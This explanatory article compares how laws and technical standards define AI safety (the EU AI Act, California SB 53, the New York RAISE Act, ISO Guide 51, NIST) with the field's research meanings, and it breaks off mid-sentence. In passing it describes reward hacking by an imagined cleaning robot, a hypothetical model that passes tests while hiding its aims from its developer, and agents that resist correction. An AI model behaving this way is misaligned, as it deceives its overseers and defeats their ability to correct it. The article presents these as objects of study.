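# How Legal Definitions of AI Safety Differ from the Research Meaning

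## Which laws and standards define AI safety, and how a legal definition works

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence might cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Since 2023 the European Union, three American states and two US presidents have issued legal texts that use the field's terms, including "safety", "systemic risk", "catastrophic risk" and "loss of control". These terms often mean something different in law, in large part because legislatures define them to settle who owes a duty and when, while researchers define them to describe something in the world.

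Most of these texts are new. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect in January 2027, and the EU began enforcing its rules on general-purpose AI models in August 2026. Courts and regulators have had little time to settle what the words mean, so the wording itself matters a lot.

### What a definition does in a statute

A statute usually lists its definitions near the front and then states its duties in the defined words. The definitions therefore decide who falls under the law, what triggers a duty and what is exempt. An invented clause makes this easier to see:

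*A company that releases a powerful AI model must report any accident in which the model injures someone. This section does not apply to models used only for research.*

If a company trains a powerful model, keeps it in-house and lets it run the machinery in its own warehouse, where it injures a worker, the company has nothing to report because it never released the model. If the clause said "trains" instead of "releases", the company would have to report the same accident. Without the word "only" in the exemption, a company that sells its model to the public but also runs experiments on it could argue that the whole clause does not apply to it.

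The choice of verb also affects when real statutes apply. California's frontier AI law, reproduced in a public database of AI legislation as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a "frontier developer" as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model. A company can therefore come under the law before it releases anything, though some of its duties begin only with release. The EU AI Act applies later. It regulates "general-purpose AI models", which can do many kinds of task and serve as components in many products. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, this definition excludes models still in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

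*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the EU's AI Act, narrowed the definition of "safety component" in July 2026 to change who is covered. An AI system that serves as a safety component of a regulated product can count as high-risk, which brings a long list of duties. According to the regulation's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles), a system performs a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property. Systems meant solely for convenience, efficiency or user assistance do not qualify. On this reading, software that keeps lift doors from closing on a passenger performs a safety function, but software that shortens the wait for the lift does not. The recitals also note that providers could not always tell whether their systems qualified under the old wording.

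Drafters also copy definitions from one another. In *Defining Technologies of our Time*, a handbook for people who write such laws, Cavello, Garcia and Tursman (2026) found definitions reused whole or lightly modified across laws with quite different goals, and they warn that changing a few words can alter a law's reach. They add that clear definitions have mattered more since 2024, when the US Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision weakened federal agencies' authority to interpret unclear statutes. This somewhat overstates the effect, since a legislature can still expressly authorize an agency to define a term, and the American frontier AI laws are state rather than federal laws.

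### Laws, bills, orders and standards

A bill doesn't bind the people and companies it covers unless it becomes law. California's SB 1047, an earlier and better-known attempt at a frontier AI law, passed the legislature, but the governor vetoed it in 2024, so its definitions never had legal force.

The text of a bill signed in New York may not be final, because the governor may sign it on the understanding that the legislature will then pass agreed changes, which KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* calls "chapter amendments". Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on this basis in December 2025 and signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the whole article, including the 2025 definitions, and put a new one in its place.

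An executive order is an instruction from the US president to federal agencies. It can affect companies through what agencies buy, fund or require under existing statutes, but the next president can revoke it. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Order 14110, President Biden's main order on AI. An executive order also cannot cancel a state law by itself. In December 2025, Trump signed an order that promised a federal standard to override state AI rules, and the White House outlined the policy in March 2026. Hayden (2026) notes in *Patchwork or Consensus?* that two earlier attempts to override state rules through legislation had failed. In a later edition of its alert, KPMG says a challenge to some state laws under the December order is still possible.

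A technical standard is a document in which experts agree on how to do something, such as managing the risks of a product. Following it is voluntary, though a law can give companies strong reasons to do so.

| Text | Kind | Status in December 2026 | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Law, binding in all member states | In force; some duties postponed | In force 1 August 2024; amended July 2026 |
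| Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary document under the AI Act | In use | Published July 2025 |
| California SB 53 | State law | In effect | Enacted 29 September 2025; in effect 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | State law | Enacted, not yet in effect | Rewritten 27 March 2026; in effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) | State law | Enacted, not yet in effect | Signed 6 July 2026; in effect 1 January 2027, framework and audit duties 1 January 2028 |
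| Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Executive order | Revoked | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| Executive Orders 14179 and 14365 (Trump) | Executive orders | In force | January 2025; December 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 22989 (terminology) and 42001 (management systems) | Voluntary international standards | Published | 2022; 2023 |
| AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute | Voluntary guidance | Published | January 2023 |
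| CEN-CENELEC standards for the AI Act | Voluntary European standards | Late | Due August 2025 |

The AI Act applies in stages, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. Bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models since August 2025. Enforcement of both began on 2 August 2026, when new transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes also took effect. A ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material took effect on 2 December 2026.

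The rules for high-risk systems, which make up most of the Act's product-safety part, do not apply yet. The July 2026 amendment moved them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys. According to its recitals, late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that the amendment left the duties on general-purpose models where they were. Those duties are the part of the Act closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers, and they already bind companies.

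### Models and systems

A model is the trained program, essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn an input into an output. People use a system, which combines a model with an interface, tools, instructions and filters. The same model can be part of a chatbot, a coding tool and a hospital's scheduling software. The distinction matters for safety because the ability to explain how to make a nerve agent is in the model, while a filter that blocks the answer may be only in the system.

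The AI Act regulates models and systems separately, with "systemic risk" as a category for models and "high-risk" as a category for systems. Supervision also differs, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. It also enforces the transparency rules and the bans, which apply to systems, when a system comes from the same company as its underlying model or is built into a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities enforce them for most other systems. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore answers to the AI Office for both, but a small firm that builds its own product on that model will usually answer to a national authority.

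The state laws impose duties on developers of models, but they do not clearly distinguish models from systems. California and New York both define an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system", wording that closely follows the definition of an AI *system* from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

### Compute thresholds

A legislature that wants to regulate only the most capable models needs a test that a company can apply in advance. The usual choice is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which the law applies to a model or presumes it to be risky. The unit is a single arithmetic operation. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. A model with 200 billion weights that trains on 10 trillion tokens needs about

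6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations.

That model would exceed the European threshold but reach only about an eighth of the American one. *Article 51* of the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk. In California, New York and Illinois, a frontier model is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. European Commission guidelines also treat a much lower figure, 10^23 operations, together with the ability to generate language, images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. However, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that models on either side of that figure may be classified differently.

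The two main thresholds also work differently in law. The European threshold is a presumption. A company can argue that its model lacks the relevant capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold. In the states, the threshold is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is.

The EU and California also have different procedures for changing their thresholds. The Commission can itself amend the EU threshold through a delegated act. In California, the Department of Technology must assess the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature, which would have to pass a new law to make any change. Computation is a rough stand-in for capability, and the European drafters treated it as one. Recital 111 of the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces,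 describes an initial threshold that needs to be adjusted over time and supplemented with tests of what models can do.

The state laws also set a revenue threshold, above which developers have heavier duties. A "large frontier developer" is one that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller companies above the compute threshold must still publish a basic report on each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

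### Frontier frameworks

The main one of those heavier duties is to publish a frontier framework, a document in which a developer describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The largest developers were already writing such documents voluntarily. SB 53 made them compulsory, partly because the legislature found that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail.

The law sets the topics a framework must cover, and the developer decides the content. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the developer uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside assessors, its protection of unreleased weights, and the risks from using its own models internally. For example, a developer might write that it will not release a model able to give expert help with a biological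 weapon until certain safeguards have passed a test. The developer chooses the capability, the safeguards and the test. It must then follow what it wrote, review the document at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to put SB 53 into practice, describes the idea as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. The amount of checking will vary by state. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a yearly independent audit from 2028, while California and New York require no such audit. In Europe, the Code of Practice asks developers of models with systemic risk for a comparable document.

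### How a voluntary standard gains legal force

The EU links technical standards to the law through a "presumption of conformity". The AI Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms, for example that a provider must manage risks or ensure human oversight. The Commission then asks the European standards bodies to work out the detail, and a joint committee of two of them, CEN and CENELEC, drafts the AI standards. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a finished standard, authorities must presume that a system which meets it also meets the Act's requirements, to the extent that the standard covers them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 40*). A standard that covers only data quality would therefore create no presumption that a system meets the requirement for human oversight.

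A company may ignore the standard and prove compliance in its own way, but it then bears the cost and uncertainty. The European Commission calls standards "voluntary, but decisive for legal certainty". That helps explain why CEN and CENELEC contributed to the postponement of binding law when they missed their August 2025 deadline. Article 40 also covers general-purpose models. Until standards for these models exist, a developer can rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance, although signing the Code does not bring the same legal presumption as following a standard.

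The American states tie their laws to standards more loosely. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how its framework incorporates national standards, international standards and industry best practices, but it does not prescribe any particular ones, as a California State Assembly analysis of the bill stressed. A standard can still become binding if a developer promises to follow it. A developer that writes in its framework that it follows NIST's guidance on risk management, and then does not, has broken its framework. New York's law sets a penalty for this of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

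In California and New York, a developer can also follow a federal text in place of the state's own standards, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. State officials may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer can then declare that it will follow that text instead. After that, failing to meet the guidance violates state law, even if the federal agency meant it only as advice.

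## What researchers mean by AI safety

Researchers use the term "AI safety" in several ways. In February 2025, US National Science Foundation grant holders and other researchers discussed its meaning at a workshop. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) concludes that no single concise definition exists. Some participants meant a precise constraint, such as a drone never hitting the ceiling, while others meant avoiding catastrophic failures in general. They agreed that safety depends on context. For example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of someone who needs assistance.

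Four meanings of "AI safety" matter most for a comparison with the law: preventing accidents, preventing catastrophe, preventing harm of any kind, and engineering a whole system to an acceptable level of risk.

### Preventing accidents

The accident meaning comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which set much of the field's early technical agenda. The paper defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". An accident happens when a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results.

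The paper sorts accidents by where the design went wrong, and uses an imaginary office-cleaning robot to illustrate them:

- The designer may give the robot the wrong objective. It then knocks over a vase because that is the faster way to clean (a negative side effect), or it switches off its own vision so that it finds no more mess (reward hacking).
- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the owners about every object. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight.
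- The objective may be right and the learning may go wrong. The robot tries putting a wet mop in an electrical socket (unsafe exploration), or applies habits from the office on a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

This meaning sets no minimum size of harm, but it covers only accidents, so it excludes cases where a person deliberately uses an AI to hurt someone. Amodei and colleagues listed privacy, security and fairness as separate concerns, which they supported but did not cover. They also avoided scenarios about superintelligent machines because they thought these tended to produce speculative and imprecise discussion.

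### Preventing catastrophe or extinction

Other researchers had those scenarios in mind from the start. The essay *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, by a founding research director of the UK's AI safety institute, says that people worried about human extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, hoping to make their concern respectable by grouping it with everyday problems such as self-driving car crashes. This worked well enough that some of them later promoted a new term, "AI existential safety", to get the original meaning back. This is one participant's recollection, and others in the field remember the history differently.

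The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long focused on extinction risk, defines the newer term precisely in its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*. It defines an existential catastrophe as one that "permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential", for example by causing extinction. Research qualifies if it analyses the most probable ways AI could cause such a catastrophe and what work could reduce the risk. Technical research also qualifies if its success could help reduce the risk to extremely low levels. One of the institute's examples is work to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to deceive their human overseers or amass resources.

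The institute also lists work that does not automatically qualify, such as preventing collisions between autonomous vehicles or preventing racial discrimination by software that predicts reoffending. Either could qualify as part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk. The definition depends on the research's purpose, so two teams could run the same experiment and only one of them would be doing existential safety research.

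A looser version also covers disasters short of extinction. *Whose Safety?* (2026) calls it the dominant definition in AI developers' frontier frameworks. Under this definition, safety researchers try to align, interpret or secure the most capable systems, and are concerned about misalignment, misuse, loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, and catastrophe in general. The *International AI Safety Report*, a large expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the term more broadly, to include malfunctions and systemic risks more generally.

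### Preventing any harm

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) give the broadest of the main definitions in *What Is AI Safety?*. Under their "Safety Conception", research counts as AI safety if and only if its purpose is "preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Work on bias, misinformation and loss of privacy therefore belongs to the field as much as work on bioterrorism does.

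The definition excludes research on who may legitimately hold power over AI and research on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, because neither is mainly about harm. It also excludes work on using AI to improve human life. But a project can have several purposes, so a paper on fairness might belong both to AI safety and to another field.

### Engineering the whole system

Safety engineers had their own meaning for "safety" long before AI researchers adopted the word. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) gives the usual definition, which is that a safe system is free from unacceptable risk of harm. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, and engineers have traditionally counted harm to human health, property and the environment. Whether a system is safe also depends on where and how people use it.

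*The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson for the principle that safety emerges from a whole system and is never a property of one component. An engineer therefore can't establish safety by examining the model alone. For example, a medical model might be acceptably safe where a doctor checks every answer but unsafe where patients act on its answers at home.

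*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that AI developers confuse safety with meeting requirements. A system can do exactly what its makers intended and still hurt people, because the makers may have intended the wrong thing or overlooked a hazard. For the same reason, the paper says that alignment, roughly the match between an AI's behaviour and human intentions or values, is not enough for safety.

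The engineering meaning of AI safety overlaps with the broad one. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting that Columbia University co-organised, defines safety as the absence of harm to people or the environment from a system's outcomes, and calls for acceptable risk thresholds suited to each sector. The engineering meaning differs in its focus on method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe it as the view that a project belongs to AI safety to the extent that it applies safety engineering methods, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

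### Should the meaning be broad or narrow?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. They propose judging a concept by whether it explains why the field's central research programmes belong together and whether it helps reduce the harms that AI causes. They do not claim that most researchers already use their broad definition.

They point out that much of the field's central technical work consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers try to make models robust to attack, train them on human preferences or study their inner workings, and none of this is necessarily linked to catastrophe. Small and large harms can also share a cause. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb instructions because of the contents of its training data. A definition limited to catastrophe would split this work arbitrarily. A definition limited to engineering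 would also make an arbitrary split, because it would leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

To support the test of reducing harm, they imagine three research communities. The first ranks projects only by how much harm they can be expected to prevent, and consults experts on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only work that uses engineering methods. The second and third will pass over some projects that would have prevented more harm. Restricting the field to future catastrophe also favours insiders, because researchers who study present models must argue that their results will carry over to future ones, and those who bother to do so are mostly people who already accept the catastrophic framing. Under the same restriction, developers could talk about distant dangers while resisting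 effective regulation.

One worry is that work on catastrophe would lose priority. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that it would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevents the most harm. They suspect it won't come first, but many researchers who favour the narrow meaning would disagree.

The paper's argument about explanation is fairly strong, though less so against the Future of Life Institute's definition, which allows work on present models when it serves a larger plan. The argument about reducing harm has a bigger weakness, because the broad community in the comparison does best only since the paper stipulates that it ranks projects correctly. Adopting a broad definition does not make a real field rank them correctly. Funders and officials might follow the news or choose whatever is easiest to measure, and could easily neglect rare but enormous risks.

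The best argument for a narrower meaning of AI safety is based on how institutions behave. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction, says that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently. Albergotti, a technology journalist, compares AI safety with the US agency for workplace safety, which protects workers from physical harm. Few people would also ask that agency to prevent discrimination, retrain workers after layoffs and cut carbon emissions. Putting bioweapons and the diversity of generated images under one name could also draw precautions against bioweapons into partisan disputes over content.

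Later events give the political argument some support. According to *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, the Trump administration and technology interests conflated AI safety with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held concerns, including extinction and unemployment. The essay says this led to some rebranding of AI safety as "AI security", although its author doubts the confusion has done much damage overall.

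Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI Bill of Rights, disputes that the narrow meaning of AI safety came first. Albergotti reports her view that early work on safe algorithms always had a broad scope and that the UK's institute narrowed it.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give good reasons not to exclude anyone from the field, and their opponents give good reasons to keep separate names for separate problems. A broad field with clearly named parts would address many of both sides' concerns, but it would not fully satisfy Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who want AI companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

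### What the research literature covers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, looked at what researchers publish rather than how they define the field. They searched the databases Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". The search ended on 1 November 2023 and yielded 2,666 papers. They found another 117 by following references to and from 11 influential papers. They then screened titles and abstracts, read the remaining papers in full, and kept 383, dropping those that did not state a clear need for safe AI or that applied only to one very specific domain.

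They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. From most to least common, these were:

1. noise and outliers in data
2. lack of monitoring
3. badly specified systems
4. lack of control over a system's behaviour
5. unsafe exploration
6. adversarial attacks
7. conditions that change over time
8. undesirable behaviour

The smallest group contained the papers that directly discuss existential risk and work on agents that modify themselves or resist correction. Papers on the mismatch between an agent's goals and human preferences were mostly in the larger group on lack of control. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues older traditions of technological safety and should not be equated with preventing extinction. Kasirzadeh has since argued in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* (2025) that a narrow focus on extinction sidelines safety and systems engineers.

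The review's design favours this conclusion to some extent. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, so the search was bound to find many papers on noisy data. The review also acknowledges leaving out most preprints, company research and online forums, where much of the work on catastrophic risk first appears. It does show that peer-reviewed research on AI safety covers much more than catastrophic risk. But most of that other research is about technical reliability, and none of the eight types is discrimination as such.

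Research on discrimination is mostly called AI ethics, and its community is quite separate from the AI safety community. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They classed 2,874 as purely safety, 2,959 as purely ethics and only 609 as mixed. In their network of co-authors, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. However, about half of authors with two or more papers had used the vocabulary of both fields. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found words for catastrophic risk only in its sample of safety papers.

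In a paper for the 2025 AIES conference on AI, ethics and society, Fearnley and Habli use the idea of "concept creep" to describe how the meaning of "safety" has changed. The idea comes from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who observed that words for harm tend to widen in meaning over time. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated and intentional aggression among children, and now includes the behaviour of adults at work. Fearnley and Habli start from the engineering meaning of "safety" and find that the term has spread to new kinds of harm, mainly systemic injustice and existential risk, and to milder harms, such as damage to emotional wellbeing.

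On this account, extinction and bias are both additions to the engineering meaning. That fits poorly with the claim that the catastrophic meaning came first, but that claim starts the history with a small group of AI researchers, while this account starts it in engineering. Fearnley and Habli support their argument with selected papers and policy documents and do not measure how common each usage is. They also decline to say whether the change is good. It encourages developers to consider more risks and to state which harms they have addressed, but it has also caused disputes within the field, and a word that covers everything would be useless in practice.

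### Safety and security

Researchers who want a tighter meaning often start by separating safety from security. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes them by intent: safety concerns unintended harm, for instance from a design flaw or a misaligned objective, while security concerns deliberate attacks. The paper illustrates this with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental errors. But an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum, so detecting tampering requires a code that depends on a secret key.

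Safety and security also differ in what they protect. Safety protects people, institutions and the environment from the AI system, while security protects the system itself, including its data, algorithms and operation, from attackers. A self-driving car may be safe in normal traffic but insecure because someone can hack it remotely.

These two tests usually agree, but they can disagree about misuse. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon and it answers. The user's intent to cause harm suggests a security problem. But nobody has broken into the system, and the likely victims are other people, which suggests a safety problem. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety issue and reserves "security" for resistance to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks.

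Singhal instead distinguishes safety from security by who sets the standard. Safety means keeping the risk from the whole system at a level society will tolerate, while security means enforcing a policy written by the system's owner, often around a single component. Singhal argues that frontier frameworks and the laws that require them mostly deliver security, because the developer chooses the thresholds and then checks whether the model stays within them. This is a fair point about who decides, but the frameworks are still relevant to safety, and Singhal accepts that restricting a model's access to dangerous tools can lower real risk.

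### Three test cases

Three hypothetical cases help clarify how the meanings differ: a company's hiring tool ranks women lower because it learned from past decisions, a chatbot encourages a distressed user to self-harm, and a capable model behaves well in tests while hiding a different aim from its developer.

| Meaning of AI safety | Biased hiring tool | Chatbot that encourages self-harm | Model that hides its aims |
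|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing accidents | Fits the wording, but the 2016 paper treats fairness separately | Yes, if the designer did not intend it | Yes, as a design failure that could cause harm |
| Preventing catastrophe | No | No | Yes |
| Preventing any harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineering the whole system | Not traditionally; often yes today | Yes | Partly |

Researchers disagree most about the hiring tool. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explicitly include bias in AI safety, while the Future of Life Institute says that a similar case, racial bias in predicting reoffending, does not automatically qualify. Fearnley and Habli cite unfair hiring as an example of how the concept has spread beyond injury, property damage and pollution.

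The chatbot case is easier to classify, because self-harm is a physical injury and fits even the traditional engineering meaning. If the chatbot only left its user anxious or lonely, the harm would count as a safety problem only in the wider recent usage. An engineer would also look beyond the model, for example at whether the product recognises a crisis and refers the user to a person who can help. The catastrophic meaning excludes the case, however serious it is for the user and their family.

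A model with hidden aims is central to the catastrophic meaning of AI safety, since the Future of Life Institute names deceiving human overseers as an existentially risky behaviour. Safety engineers can treat the deception as a hazard, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini think traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harms from autonomous AI agents. The two accounts of security also classify this case differently. Lin and colleagues would call it a safety problem because it arises from a misaligned objective and involves no attacker. Under Singhal's account, it is a security breach because a model that deceives its developer has broken the developer's policy.

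Two research senses of AI safety are enough for a comparison with legal texts. In the *broad sense*, AI safety means preventing or reducing any harm from the development and use of AI. This includes most of what the accident and engineering meanings cover. In the *catastrophic sense*, it means preventing harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, whether from misuse, an accident or loss of control. Researchers have not agreed on how large such a harm must be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini tie the catastrophic meaning to future systems, but frontier frameworks now apply the same concerns to models that companies already sell. A rule against biased hiring tools is therefore a safety rule only in the broad sense, while a rule against models that deceive their developers can be a safety rule in both senses.

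## Safety in technical standards and product law

Most technical standards for AI use "safe" as safety engineers do, to mean that a product's remaining risk is low enough to accept. The EU's AI Act uses much of the same vocabulary because lawmakers wrote it largely as a product safety law. This vocabulary works well for lifts and medical devices, but less well for a model that can attempt almost any task.

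### Freedom from risk that is not tolerable

ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, publish a guide for committees that write safety requirements. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". That phrase depends on four other definitions:

- Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment.
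- A hazard is a potential source of harm.
- Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity.
- Tolerable risk is the level "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society".

A product can therefore be safe and still hurt people. Kitchen knives cut many fingers, but people accept the risk because a blunt knife is useless. The tolerable level of risk also depends on cost and on what is technically achievable, so committees are supposed to review it as technology improves. Guide 51 discourages the label "safe" because buyers may take it as a promise of no risk, and recommends "protective helmet" instead of "safety helmet".

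To reduce risk to a tolerable level, a manufacturer identifies the likely users, the intended use and the "reasonably foreseeable misuse", then lists the hazards and estimates the risk from each. If a risk is too high, the manufacturer first changes the design, then adds guards, and finally warns users, because guards can fail and people ignore instructions. "Misuse" here means any use the supplier did not intend but could have predicted, such as a child standing on an open oven door. AI safety researchers usually use the word more narrowly, to mean a person deliberately using an AI to cause harm.

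Guide 51 also explains that "safe" means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm", rather than from all hazards. Many researchers who work on catastrophic risk are concerned with hazards that nobody has yet recognised in a product, or that are unlikely to cause harm in any given year. The formal definition of risk can account for an unlikely but very severe harm, but it accounts for unrecognised hazards much less well, because manufacturers can't estimate the risk from a hazard they haven't identified.

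### Defined conditions and working safeguards

NIST, the US standards institute, took the definition of safety in its voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. Under this definition, AI systems should not, "under defined conditions, lead to a state" in which "human life, health, property, or the environment is endangered". The definition includes no tolerable level of risk, so it is stricter than Guide 51 within the defined conditions, but it sets no requirements outside them.

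Functional safety is a narrower idea. The *safety* entry in Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, says the word can change its meaning completely in combinations such as "functional safety". In IEC 61508, the basic standard on the subject, functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A factory press, for example, may have a light curtain that stops the machine when a hand breaks the beam. Functional safety concerns whether the curtain and its control circuit will work when needed. IEC 61508 sets numerical limits on how often such protection may fail. At the standard's highest level, a protective function in continuous use must fail dangerously less than once in 100 million hours.

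The car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions. But a driver-assistance camera can mistake a white lorry for the sky even when nothing has broken. The industry therefore wrote a second standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise while a system works as designed, as many AI failures do.

| Definition | Assumed purpose | Assumed conditions | Harms it covers |
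|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 | The supplier's intended use, plus foreseeable misuse | Predictable users and settings, from production to disposal | Harm to health, property or the environment |
| TS 5723, as NIST uses it | Implied by the conditions | Someone has defined them | Danger to life, health, property or the environment |
| Functional safety | A specified protective function | Specified demands on that function | Harm that follows if the function fails |

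All of these assumptions hold for a warehouse robot. Its maker knows it moves boxes, can specify the floor and lighting, and can list the ways it might crush or trip someone.

### What the EU AI Act inherits

*Standardisation work in support of AI Act*, a set of slides by André, a Commission official, describes the Act as product safety legislation with a fundamental rights layer. Article 3(2) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, which is almost exactly Guide 51's definition. Article 9, on high-risk systems, also follows the engineers' order of measures: better design, then other controls, then information for the user. The provider must be able to judge the remaining risk acceptable.

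The Act protects three interests, "health, safety and fundamental rights", and the third is new. A hiring tool that ranks women lower is high-risk mainly because it threatens fundamental rights. Including these rights gives the Act a wider reach than Guide 51, but it also puts discrimination into a formula that engineers designed for injuries. Teichmann points out in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that the Act sets no numerical threshold for such harms. Providers, standards bodies and regulators have to work out how much bias is an acceptable residual risk, and the answer is partly political.

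Teichmann also reads Article 9 as including a principle from industrial safety, that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company may stop reducing risk when the next step would cost far more than it is worth. The Act does not use the phrase. Article 9 requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as "technically feasible", which on its face gives cost less weight.

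The older meaning survives most clearly in the term "safety component". The definition, as amended by the European Parliament and Council in July 2026, covers components with a safety function and any component whose failure would endanger people or property. The second part limits the exemption for convenience features. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift is a safety component if a fault could make the lift move with its doors open. The definition doesn't cover harm to rights, which the Act addresses through a separate list of high-risk uses, such as hiring and law enforcement.

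The definition of risk in Article 3(2) covers a chatbot that encourages a user to self-harm, because the harm is to health. But the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply only to safety components, other regulated products and listed uses, and an ordinary companion chatbot is usually none of these. Those duties don't obviously cover a model that hides its aims from its developer either. If the Act covers such a model at all, it does so under systemic risk, its category for the most capable general-purpose models.

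### Two harms with the same expected loss

Combining probability with severity makes unlike harms comparable, at least on paper. Suppose that a driver-assistance system causes ten fatal crashes in an average year, with one death in each. Another AI system has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that kills a million people. The expected losses are equal:

10 × 1 = 10 deaths a year

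1/100,000 × 1,000,000 = 10 deaths a year

The law can treat these risks differently, because both Guide 51 and the AI Act refer to a "combination" of probability and severity, which need not be a simple product. Dutch planners, for example, have long used a stricter rule for accidents at hazardous plants, under which the frequency they tolerate falls a hundredfold when the number of deaths rises tenfold.

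The driver-assistance system's risk is also much easier to measure. After ten years it will have killed about 100 people, enough for engineers to estimate its death rate to within about 20%. The other system will almost certainly have caused no disaster in that time, but ten years without one rule out, with 95% confidence, only annual probabilities above about 26%. At 26%, the expected loss would be 260,000 deaths a year. Confirming a probability of 1 in 100,000 from experience alone would take about 300,000 years of operation without a disaster.

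Suppose, then, that nobody knows the probability, and that informed estimates run from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is now anywhere from 0.1 to 1,000 deaths a year, so the second system could be a hundred times less risky than the first or a hundred times more. Averaging the estimates doesn't help much. If an assessor is 99% confident in the lowest estimate and gives the highest a mere 1%, the result is

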